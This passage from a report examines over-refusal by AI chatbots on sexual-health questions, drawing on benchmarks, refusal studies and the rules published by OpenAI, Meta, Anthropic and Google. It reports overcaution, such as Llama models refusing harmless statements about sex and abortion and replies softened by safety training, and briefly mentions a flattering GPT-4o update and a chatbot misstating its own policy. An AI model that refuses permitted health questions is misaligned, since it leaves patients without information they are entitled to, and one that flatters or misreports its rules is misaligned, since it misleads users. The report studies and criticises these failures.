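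OR-Bench comes closer because one of its ten categories is sexual. Its makers used language models to generate about 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are not. A model's result in the sexual category would be more useful to a clinic than its overall score, but a prompt about sex is not necessarily a health question, so the clinic would still have to look at the prompts.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a refusal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used software to look for set phrases at the start of each reply, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This takes little work, but it misses replies that begin politely and then leave out everything useful. Their list also includes "no" followed by a comma or full stop. That may do little harm in the classification tasks they used, but on health questions it would count "No, you can't catch HIV from a toilet seat" as a refusal.

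Kim and Kim used another language model to judge the replies. It also had to identify pseudo-compliance, their term for partial refusals and overly cautious replies, and not count these as proper answers. The judge agreed closely with human raters, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. A test of this type can catch some softened answers, but a judge without medical knowledge might miss that a reply about a broken condom omitted the 72-hour limit for PEP.

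### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models for safety, security and privacy. Its over-refusal score averages results from XSTest, 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar tests. The table shows this score beside the paper's score for handling harmful requests and content safely. Both run from 0 to 100, and a higher over-refusal score means fewer needless refusals.

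| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 88.3 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.9 | 95.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.3 | 97.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.4 | 98.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.2 | 99.3 |

Deniz and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best safety score of the 20 leading models but refused one in three harmless requests, which they call the "safety tax". Across all the models, however, the correlation between scores for safety and for answering harmless requests was weak, at −0.22, where −1 would mean that every gain in one brought a matching loss in the other.

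The trade-off between safety and answering harmless prompts also varies a lot between individual models. Grok 4 Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same safety score, but Grok refused fewer harmless prompts. Qwen3.5 did worse than Gemini on both safety and harmless prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15 points higher than Claude 3.5 Haiku on harmless prompts and about two points lower on harmful ones. By contrast, OpenAI's score on harmless prompts fell from 94.4 for GPT-4o to 87.9 for GPT-5 mini, although these two models differ in size as well as age.

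The company models in the table are mostly the smaller, faster versions. The researchers tested them in November and December 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. The researchers also left the companies' moderation filters on to test what users encounter, so some apparent refusals may have come from a filter. The score combines four tests and many subjects, so readers cannot tell from it whether a model refuses questions about sex more often than questions about weapons or drugs.

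### What models have refused about sex and abortion

The closest evidence on sexual subjects comes from studies designed to measure something else. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 400 everyday moral statements and asked what share of people would probably agree with each. One statement was "It's normal for married couples to have sexual relations." Meta's Llama 3.1-405B declined to estimate how many people agree, on the grounds that its answer could help to "facilitate sexual activity between adults and minors".

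Nothing in the statement concerns minors, and the word "married" suggests that it is about adults. The model seems to have learned this refusal for child-abuse requests and produced it in response to the word "sexual". One reply is not proof, but the model's other refusals fit this explanation. It refused nine of the 400 statements in all. Five of the nine were plainly about sex, including "It's okay to have sex on camera" and "It's wrong to have weird sexual fantasies." A sixth was about abortion.

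Nine refusals in 400 is about 2%, and most of the other models refused nothing. The small Llama-3.1-8B refused 20 statements, while the medium-sized Llama-3.1-70B answered all 400, so refusals did not simply rise or fall with model size. The small model's refusals fell from 20 to 8 when the researchers added a table explaining the answer options, so wording mattered too. They ran these tests in August 2024, and the Llama 3.1 models are now old.

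Llama-3.1-8B also refused in a survey about abortion. *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to fill in a questionnaire about stigma as each of 627 fictional women who had had abortions, described by age, education, religion and other traits. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 8.3%, 8.8% and 10.2% of the women in three separate runs. The other five models, including GPT-5.4 and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, never refused.

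Some refusals included the explanation, in nearly these words, that the model could not "promote or condone" abortion. Other refusals gave as reasons that the answer options were stigmatising or that the request involved a minor. The refusals varied between runs. The model refused at least once for 107 women, but in every run for only 17 of them. Sending the request again would often have produced an answer, whereas the model persistently refused the hospital researchers' questions about clinical records.

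Refusal rates differed between groups. The percentages below are the share of the invented women who received at least one refusal in three runs.

| Characteristic | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 to 18: 60.0% | 19 to 24: 6.6% |
| Education | Less than high school: 61.2% | Some college: 4.2% |
| Religiosity | Very religious: 42.6% | Somewhat religious: 7.8% |
| Race or ethnicity | "Other": 75.0% | White: 8.1% |

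Some of these groups are small, with only 35 teenagers and 40 women in the "Other" category. The groups also overlap. The researchers allowed at most seven of the teenagers to have attended college, so the table cannot separate the effect of youth from that of little schooling. The prompt template would have described each woman in the "Other" category as "a Other woman", which may have confused a small model. Sharma and colleagues' worry is still reasonable, because the model was most likely to refuse to answer as some of the women whose experience of stigma the questionnaire was designed to capture. However, a real patient who mentions her age or religion is not asking a model to play a role, and the researchers did not test whether it would also refuse to answer her.

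Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues examined the effect of identity on a larger scale, but without sexual questions. They asked 16 openly available models to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a Black person, a transgender man or a Christian. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was, or how offensive it was. On average, they refused 1.4% of the logic tasks, 5.6% of the politeness tasks and 14.7% of the offensiveness tasks. All the tasks were harmless, so the sensitivity of the subject alone seems to have raised the refusal rate about tenfold.

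Refusal rates also varied with the identity mentioned in the request. Averaged across models and tasks, the rate was 14.7% for requests that mentioned a Black person, 8.3% for a transgender man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. Google's Gemma2-9B refused almost no offensiveness tasks without a persona but 13% with one. Caution may be justified when a model is asked to speak for a whole group, so these figures do not show how it would respond to a transgender man asking about his own cervical screening.

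Refusal rates depended most on the model, then on the task, and then on the persona. On the offensiveness tasks, Llama2-13B refused 87% of requests, Llama3-8B 23%, Llama3.1-8B 6% and Llama3.2-3B 0.1%. Refusals also fell from 17% to zero between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen of the same size. Google's first Gemma models hardly refused anything, but some of their successors refused more. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a newer model will refuse less, and has to test the one it intends to use.

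### Changing the refusals in the training examples

Kim and Kim asked whether the standard apology at the start of a refusal makes over-refusal worse. They took four small models that had not yet learned to act as assistants, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary requests with answers and 256 harmful requests with refusals. They kept the requests the same but used three versions of the refusals, which gave an apology and a reason, only an apology, or only a reason. When asked "How do I blow up a house?", a model trained on reasons alone still gave no instructions and replied that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous.

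The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column shows how often it properly answered XSTest's harmless prompts, and the other columns show how often it complied with harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

| Refusals in training | Harmless prompts answered | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
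| Apology only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving out the apology reduced false refusals from 61% to 29%. They fell further, to 20%, when the reason named the requested act, for example "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal". With the same two changes, Mistral-7B, another of the four models, went from answering 49% of harmless prompts to 75% and then 83%. It also became slightly less safe, complying with 8% of the MaliciousInstruct requests after training on reasons that named the request, compared with none after the usual training. Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as rare, which is fair for most of their results, but a developer worried about the most serious requests might not accept it.

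The apology seems to matter partly because its wording never changes, which makes it easy for the model to associate with a word in the prompt. When Kim and Kim replaced it with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, even though that phrase is not a refusal. When they used 15 different ways of declining, it answered 55%. They also checked which part of each of 79 harmless prompts most influenced the model. After training with apologies, it was a risky-looking word in 48 prompts. After training on reasons alone, it was a meaningful part of the request in 78.

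They then tested single words by putting the apology only into refusals of requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot", and leaving all the other refusals as reasons. The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" changed little. The same pattern appeared when each of those three was the chosen word. The result for "money" is less clear. The rate fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other four was, so most of the drop was not specific to that word. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts.

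None of the five words in Kim and Kim's experiment was sexual. The mechanism should work the same way for "anal" or "condom", but a developer's training data may contain many more refusals with sexual words than Kim and Kim's did with "shoot", and possibly more health questions to balance them. The experiment was also much smaller in scale than the training of a commercial chatbot, using small models and a few hundred safety examples.

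A clinic that rents a finished model cannot rewrite the model's training examples, but it can put examples into the system prompt. Kim and Kim tried something similar by showing the untrained Llama model a handful of sample exchanges before each question. The model answered 52% of XSTest's harmless prompts when the two safety examples included an apology and a reason, and 81% when they included only the reason. Kim and Kim did not test whether this works on a model that has already been through a company's own safety tuning.

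## What company rules allow adults to ask

When a model refuses a question about anal sex, published rules are the best way to find out whether its developer intended the refusal. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and gives examples of good and bad replies. When the first draft came out in May 2024, Joanne Jang of OpenAI said in The Verge's *OpenAI's Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI* that it would help people tell a bug from a principle they disagree with.

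### From "not safe for work" to "erotica"

One of the six rules in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) is not to respond with "NSFW (not safe for work) content". Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* pointed out that this label can cover medical questions too. According to the magazine Reason, OpenAI's examples showed that the model should not write "a steamy story about two people having sex in a train" but should answer the question "what happens when a penis goes into a vagina".

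The person asking that question gives no reason and uses plain words. OpenAI (2025) kept the example in the October 2025 Spec, under a heading about scientific or medical contexts. A patient should therefore not have to claim to be a student or use Latin terms to get an answer. The approved reply explains the biology, beginning with arousal and erection. OpenAI marks the refusal "I can't help with generating erotic content" as a violation.

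In February 2025 OpenAI replaced the NSFW rule with a ban on erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, and extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, creative and other suitable contexts. On the company's forum, in *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, one user wondered whether this allowed NSFW messages, and another read the same sentence as ruling them out. By October 2025 OpenAI had changed "creative" to "artistic". The list of exceptions does not mention medicine, but the introduction to that part of the Spec does.

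Changing the label from "not safe for work" to "erotica" helps patients. Whether something is safe for work depends on who might see the screen, so a description of a genital ulcer could count as unsafe. Erotica is a narrower category that excludes most of what a sexual-health clinic discusses.

OpenAI also changed how the model should handle the train story. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, the approved reply is to decline to write explicit content and then offer a non-graphic story. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call this style "safe completion" and date its adoption in the Spec to September 2025. It works well for fiction, because the user still gets a story and knows what is missing. If a model took the same approach to a question about rectal swabs, it would soften its answer even though the rule allows the explicit part.

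### What the rules say about vague advice

In its 2024 draft, OpenAI told the model to inform people about medical subjects without giving regulated advice, and to keep any disclaimer short. In OpenAI's example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. The ideal reply names the usual cause, lists others and explains when to see a doctor, while the bad reply just states a diagnosis. By analogy, the model should tell a man with discharge from his penis that gonorrhoea and chlamydia are common causes and that he needs a test, but not that he has gonorrhoea.

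The October 2025 version also has an example of too little help. A user on a video call asks whether he is chopping vegetables correctly. One reply that OpenAI marks as a violation only recommends "consulting professional guidance", with the note "Refuses to be helpful". Only telling a man whose condom broke last night to "speak to a healthcare provider" is much the same. OpenAI also commits to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", and the 72-hour limit for PEP seems to qualify.

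In an example about a gas leak, by contrast, OpenAI prefers the tentative suggestion that the user "might consider leaving the area" to a list of specific steps. The rule behind this example covers advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong, so it hardly applies to advice to go to a clinic today. But a model trained on this reply might also be tentative about PEP.

### What a deployer can change

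OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules apply everywhere. Only OpenAI can change system rules, which it might do for a particular product or age group. The ban on erotica is a system rule.

What most people call a system prompt counts as a developer message in the Spec when a clinic writes it. Developer messages rank below the ban on erotica, so a clinic cannot lift that ban by telling the model that its users are adults. Counselling doesn't require lifting the ban, because the rules already include an exception for medical contexts. The clinic can still use its prompt to establish the medical context and ask for plain words.

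A deployer has much more freedom to restrict the model. It can bar a shopping assistant from discussing any sexual topic, and OpenAI wants the model to obey. OpenAI says it allows this because companies with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. That may be true of shops, but a patient whose clinic offers only one chatbot can't easily switch.

A clinic will find it harder to use a model for advice on drugs than on sex. Men who use crystal methamphetamine during sex may inject it, and a counsellor may want to explain how to inject with less risk of HIV. The October 2025 Spec has a root rule, which no deployer can override, against giving detailed steps for illicit or harmful activities. The model may give neutral facts about methamphetamine, including its dangers, but on a strict reading it must not give instructions for injecting it, although harm-reduction services do.

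Under another root rule, the model should translate or summarise text that a user supplies, even if it would not normally write such content. A patient who speaks a different language from his doctor could therefore have his own explicit account of what happened translated for the clinic.

### The October 2026 version

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them as a guide for situations that instructions do not explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The company's highest-level commitments, including the one on safety-critical information, are unchanged, and the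 order of authority is fundamentally the same. The rule on erotica and its medical exception therefore probably work much as they did a year earlier.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on using context, such as earlier messages, to understand what a person wants. This could help patients, since a model that considers earlier messages could recognise "he came inside me" as an answer to a clinical question. OpenAI also defines human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a fair description of good counselling.

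Care is less straightforward, because it includes following "relevant social and professional norms". It is usually impolite to mention anal sex, but a clinician taking a sexual history has to ask about it. A model that followed the social norm would soften its answer, when the professional norm calls for a frank one. The word "relevant" suggests that the professional norm should take priority in a health conversation.

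### Adult mode

After the first draft appeared, many users and developers asked OpenAI for what it calls a "grown-up mode". In February 2025 the company wrote that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts while strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, and users expected it that December. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that as of September 2026, after repeated delays, adult mode had no launch date and requests for erotica were still subject to the existing restrictions.

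In a forum post titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a frustrated user described asking ChatGPT about the plan. ChatGPT replied that it would never allow explicit content again, which contradicted Altman's announcement. A chatbot's explanation of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are, including when it tells a patient that policy prevents an answer.

Patients do not need adult mode to get frank advice. Permission to write erotica is separate from permission to give people detailed answers about their own bodies and risks. In May 2024, OpenAI approved a plain answer about intercourse while still wanting its model to decline a request for a steamy story. A company could also permit erotica and still train its model to refer every medical question to a doctor.

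Allowing erotica for adults could still affect how models handle sexual-health questions. Training a model to write erotica might weaken its tendency to refuse whenever a sexual word appears. But if OpenAI sorted requests for adult mode by vocabulary, it could put questions about anal sex behind the same age check as pornography. Adults who preferred not to prove their age might then lose access to advice that the rules allow all adults to have.

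The ban covers some health work. A charity might want an explicit story in which two men use a condom, because arousing material may hold readers' attention better than a leaflet. The story would promote safer sex, but it would still be erotica, so the model could offer only a non-graphic version unless the artistic exception applied.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chat. Advice about an anal swab is neither a depiction of a sex act nor erotic chat. The company's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats needless caution as a real downside and lets deployers adjust Claude's defaults within the usage policy. A clinic can therefore ask for blunt language about anal sex but not for pornography. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's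 emphasis on character and virtue. That emphasis may make it harder to check a particular refusal against the constitution.

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Developers who build on Gemini can relax its filter for sexually explicit content, but not its protections against child abuse material.

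Meta's 2024 policy for Llama 3.1 bans sexual solicitation, sexual violence and the illegal supply of obscene material to minors, but it has no general ban on erotica for adults. Its ban on the unlicensed practice of medicine matters more to a sexual-health service. The policy applies to deployers, who can download Llama, retrain it and choose their own filters. It does not set rules for the model's replies, so it did not require Llama 3.1 to refuse the statement that sex is normal for married couples.

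### Forbidden answers and failed answers

When a product blocks an answer that the company's rules permit, something has failed, usually a filter or the model's training. If the rules forbid the answer, the refusal is intended, and anyone who objects has to argue with the company about the rule. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the Spec as covering all the reasons the company intends its models to refuse. OpenAI later added that the public version may omit details but is fully consistent with what it intends. A refusal that contradicts a published example is therefore hard to defend as policy.

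The table applies the October 2025 Spec to requests from adults.

| Request | Rule | If the model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| How HIV passes during anal sex | Permitted | Failure |
| An explicit story in which two men use a condom | Forbidden, unless it counts as artistic | Probably intended |
| Steps for injecting methamphetamine with less risk | Forbidden on a strict reading | Probably intended |
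| An STI question to a shopping assistant told to avoid sex | Permitted by OpenAI, excluded by the shop | Intended by the shop |

More than one company's rules can apply to the same message. OpenAI's Spec gives its models no reason to refuse a factual question about masturbation. But if a clinic uses the model through Microsoft, the default filter blocks such a question. This is not a false positive under Microsoft's written definition, even though OpenAI would want its model to answer. The clinic can fix this by changing the filter setting, but not by rewriting its system prompt.

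Egli's complaint dates from 2023, before OpenAI had published a Spec to compare a refusal with. By December 2024, when Mehta and colleagues wrote that models "might censor some words", the Spec already required a plain answer about a penis and a vagina. If an OpenAI model did censor such words in a health question, it was not following the company's rules.

Such failures are to be expected. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports significant gaps and cites an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Spec prohibits this. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the same admission about the October 2026 version and concludes that only use can show how well the models follow it. A clinic can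 learn from the rules which answers a model should give, but it still has to test the finished product with its patients' questions.

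## Stricter rules for teenagers

If an adult asks ChatGPT how HIV passes during anal sex, OpenAI's rules call for a plain answer. If OpenAI believes the user is under 18, extra rules apply, and the same question may get a more cautious reply. Meta also has separate rules for under-18s, which explicitly restrict sexual-health advice.

### How OpenAI sorts users by age

ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026, is a version of the chatbot for people aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get this version if they state an age in that range or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may look at the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed.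 OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would default to the safer settings whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

That default protects more teenagers but also puts more adults in the teen version. Adults moved there get an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. If Persona confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age.

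TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode and resented having to hand over personal details to leave it. OpenAI admits that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate on its help page. Someone too embarrassed to ask a doctor about a rectal swab may not want to show their face or passport to prove their age before asking a chatbot.

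Teenagers mistaken for adults get the adult rules, so a 16-year-old who successfully lies about their age may get a franker answer than one who tells the truth. After the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes replies more cautious, which teenagers also cannot turn off. A parent with a linked account may be able to turn it off, but other teen protections stay in place. Parents cannot read the conversations. The parental alerts OpenAI describes cover dangers such as self-harm and eating disorders, so a question about chlamydia should not trigger one. However, parents can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, so a teenager whose condom broke at midnight might have to wait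 until morning to learn about PEP.

### What OpenAI's teen rules leave open

The teen version is based on the Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added to its Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, encourage teenagers to seek support from people offline, treat them neither as children nor as adults, and be transparent. The model should take extra care with subjects including "romantic or sexualized roleplay" and "graphic or explicit content".

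Neither this announcement nor the one for ChatGPT for Teens mentions sex education, contraception or STIs. The rest of the Model Spec still applies to teenagers, so its exception for medical contexts should too. A question about chlamydia is not roleplay and can be answered without graphic detail. On this reading, a 16-year-old should get roughly the same facts as an adult.

Two parts of the announcement could still lead a model to withhold information. A cautious model might treat an accurate answer about anal sex as explicit. The list of subjects that need extra care also includes "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". OpenAI may have meant hidden self-harm or abuse, but a boy who writes "please don't tell my mum, the condom broke" is also asking to keep something unsafe secret. If the model mainly urged him to tell his mother, he might not learn about the 72-hour deadline.

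The ban on roleplay may also keep teenagers from rehearsing difficult conversations, which can be useful. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the ban applies even when the purpose is educational. A girl who wants to practise telling her boyfriend that she has chlamydia could ask ChatGPT to help her plan the conversation, but it might refuse to play the boyfriend.

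Press coverage can make the rules sound stricter than they are. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) has a headline that suggests the chatbot won't discuss sex at all, but the article mentions only "romantic or sexual chats". A teenager who saw the headline might not bother to ask about STIs.

Developers who build their own services for teenagers can avoid some of this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced written policies on subjects such as graphic sexual content, for use with a classifier that takes the policy as input along with the text. OpenAI warns that poorly defined policies can cause "overly broad filtering" and encourages developers to adapt its versions. A youth clinic could add a sentence permitting advice on STIs and contraception.

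### Meta's line between facts and advice

*Leaked documents show Meta cracking down on access to abortion information* (Parmar, *Mother Jones*, February 2026) reports on Meta's internal rules for its chatbot's conversations with under-18s. *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* (KFF Health News) quotes the central rule, which bans "content that provides advice or opinion about sexual health".

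Flanders, who writes for the anti-abortion group Live Action, welcomes the restrictions. According to Flanders's article, *Amid lawsuits, is Meta trying to protect minors from abortion content?*, the ban covers reproductive anatomy, puberty, menstrual health, STI and HIV prevention, contraception, consent education and abstinence. The chatbot is also not supposed to teach teenagers how to use condoms or period products.

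The rules on abortion are stricter. They forbid the chatbot from giving information that helps a user get an abortion, including the locations of providers, and list "You can go to Planned Parenthood to get an abortion" as an example of a forbidden reply. The chatbot also may not express a value judgement for or against abortion.

Meta disputed the report. In *Meta blocks AI chatbot from discussing abortion with minors*, Quiñones quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta's AIs give teenagers factual information on sexual health but "refrain from offering advice or opinions". This is compatible with the leaked wording if the chatbot may state facts about the listed subjects but not give advice on them. Flanders quotes another rule that is harder to reconcile with the statement, because it blocks content that "discusses" or "describes" sex acts. Read literally, that rule would stop the chatbot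 from saying even that HIV can pass during anal sex.

Suppose a 16-year-old boy asks Meta's chatbot where he can get tested after having sex without a condom. Meta says the chatbot may answer with facts. The ban on giving locations, as quoted, concerns abortion, so it should not prevent the chatbot from naming a clinic that tests for STIs. But Planned Parenthood offers both abortions and STI tests, and a model trained not to mention it as an abortion provider might also avoid mentioning it when asked about chlamydia tests.

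His next questions would be harder to answer without giving advice. The table separates the facts the chatbot could state from what a counsellor would add, assuming the boy was the receptive partner in anal sex.

| Question | Fact | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Where can I get tested? | Sexual-health clinics test for STIs | Choose a clinic that offers rectal swabs |
| Can I test today? | A test can miss a recent infection | Go back for another test after the window period |
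| It happened last night. Is there anything I can take? | PEP must start within 72 hours of exposure | Go to a clinic or emergency department today |

A skilful writer could rephrase most of this advice as general facts, such as "people who have had receptive anal sex need a rectal swab". The boy would then have to work out that this applies to him, which he can't do if he doesn't know what "receptive" means. A counsellor's job is largely to make that connection for the patient. A model trained to avoid making it will tend to give softened answers, even if every fact it states is correct.

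Meta is also reluctant for reasons besides age. Global News reported that an earlier set of Meta's chatbot rules prohibited definitive healthcare advice in phrases such as "I recommend".

### The case for strict rules

Meta came under pressure to be stricter after Reuters revealed in August 2025 that its earlier rules let chatbots flirt with children. Passages quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre allowed a chatbot to describe a child as attractive, and one example of an acceptable reply admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*, the rules did forbid describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called some sections erroneous and removed those that permitted flirting. Later that month, it introduced interim restrictions that stopped its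 chatbots from discussing romantic or sexualised content with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025).

Flirtatious chatbots could make grooming easier. An adult who wants to abuse a child may first try to make sexual conversation seem normal, and a chatbot that flirts with a 13-year-old could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Minors may also be more inclined to trust AI systems too much and to rely on them emotionally, according to research cited in *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on rewriting chatbot replies for teenagers.

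A company that uses one set of rules for everyone from 13 to 17 also has to consider its youngest users. Advice that suits a 17-year-old in a relationship may be wrong for a 13-year-old, and the company may not know which of them is asking. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles, recommends more protection for younger users.

Families disagree about contraception, abortion and when it is right to have sex, and many parents want to advise their children themselves. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old what to do takes over part of the parents' role without knowing the child or the family. It can still be useful if it gives facts and leaves the advice to parents. Parents' authority is the best argument for Meta's line, and it also explains why the rules exclude value judgements on either side of the abortion debate.

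Companies also face legal and political pressure. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta, alleging that it failed to protect children from predators. According to Flanders, court documents showed that in Meta's own tests, an unreleased chat product failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation about 70% of the time. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots. A record of a chatbot flirting with a child can become evidence in such a case, while an unanswered question about chlamydia is rarely noticed, so a company's lawyers have more reason to worry about permissive rules than about strict ones.

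Most of these arguments support a ban on flirting, sexual roleplay and pornography. Only the arguments about parents and about a 13-year-old's maturity apply directly to STI advice. The rules that Reuters exposed let chatbots treat children as objects of desire, and a company can forbid that while still letting its chatbots explain how to use a condom.

### The case against

A 16-year-old who has sex can catch the same infections as an adult and has the same 72 hours to start PEP. He may also have fewer people to ask. If he hasn't told his parents that he is gay, he can't easily tell them what kind of sex he had, and if someone in his family is abusing him, telling him to talk to a "trusted adult" at home could put him in danger.

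Some young people ask chatbots things they would not ask an adult. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) interviewed two primary-school teachers who had used a chatbot in science lessons. One said that pupils "feel very safe because they're just communicating with a chatbot", citing a child who asked how to kiss a girl in secret. The teacher saw this as a reason for stronger filters. But if children take questions to a chatbot because they feel unable to ask an adult, a refusal may leave them with nobody to ask.

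The law often gives teenagers some privacy in STI care. In the United States, state laws let minors consent to STI testing and treatment themselves, though some set a minimum age. These laws already limit parents' authority over STI care, and a chatbot that helps a 16-year-old find a test is giving him help that a clinic could legally give too.

Some strict rules may undermine protection from abuse. Meta's list of restricted subjects includes consent education, which teaches young people that they can say no and that pressure from an adult is wrong. A girl who asks whether her coach is allowed to touch her needs advice as well as a definition of consent. She needs someone to tell her that the coach's behaviour is wrong and where to get help.

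Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that Meta is willing to direct teenagers to extra sources on suicide and eating disorders but not to information about safe abortions. His comparison is also useful for STIs, because a company that worries about a chatbot's medical judgement can still have it name a clinic, where a professional takes over. OpenAI's commitment to encourage offline support also favours such referrals, as long as "support" includes a clinic and not just a parent. The excerpted advice in OpenAI's *Tips for talking to your teen about AI* lists a parent or a teacher first among the people to turn to with sensitive questions about health or relationships.

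### MinorBench and the value of a refusal

Khoo and colleagues, who work for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, built MinorBench to test whether models refuse unsuitable questions from children. They wrote 299 prompts in six categories, based partly on questions pupils had asked school chatbots, and tested six models on them with four system prompts. The first system prompt described the model as a teaching assistant for children, and the second described it as a maths tutor for 12-year-olds. The third added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant, and the fourth added another to keep replies safe and appropriate for the child's age.

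The table shows what share of the prompts in the sexual category each model refused.

| Model | Assistant for children | Maths tutor | Nothing irrelevant | Safe and appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 90% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 52% | 98% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 6% | 36% | 96% | 52% |
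| R1 distilled | 6% | 10% | 14% | 24% |

Khoo and colleagues conclude that explicit child-safety instructions dramatically increase refusals, but the highest rates mostly came from the third prompt, which doesn't mention safety. A model told to act as a maths tutor and ignore irrelevant questions will decline a question about kissing because it is off-topic, just as it will decline one about football. When the researchers added the safety instruction, refusals of sexual prompts fell for four of the six models. Perhaps some models treated the instruction as permission to answer in a suitable way.

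The researchers also attribute the jump between the first two prompts to the mention of a 12-year-old. They may be right, but the second prompt also gave the model a new job, so the effect of age alone is unclear. All six models are now old, and how a model responds to a 12-year-old in a maths lesson is weak evidence of how it would respond to a 16-year-old seeking an STI test.

MinorBench can treat ordinary sex education as something a model should refuse. Its sexual category includes "detailed discussions of sexual acts and reproductive health that are inappropriate for minors", and one of the prompts is "How do I kiss someone?" The category's explanation lists abortion and "certain aspects of sexual health" as adult topics, without specifying which aspects.

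The scoring favours refusal in two further ways. A second model judges each reply, under instructions to count referring the child to a professional as a refusal. "I can't discuss that" and "a sexual-health clinic can test you" would therefore both improve a model's score, although only the second would help a teenager. Unlike XSTest, MinorBench also has no harmless questions for comparison, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A developer who chose a model by this score could end up with one that is useless for sexual health.

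### When researchers count refusals as failures

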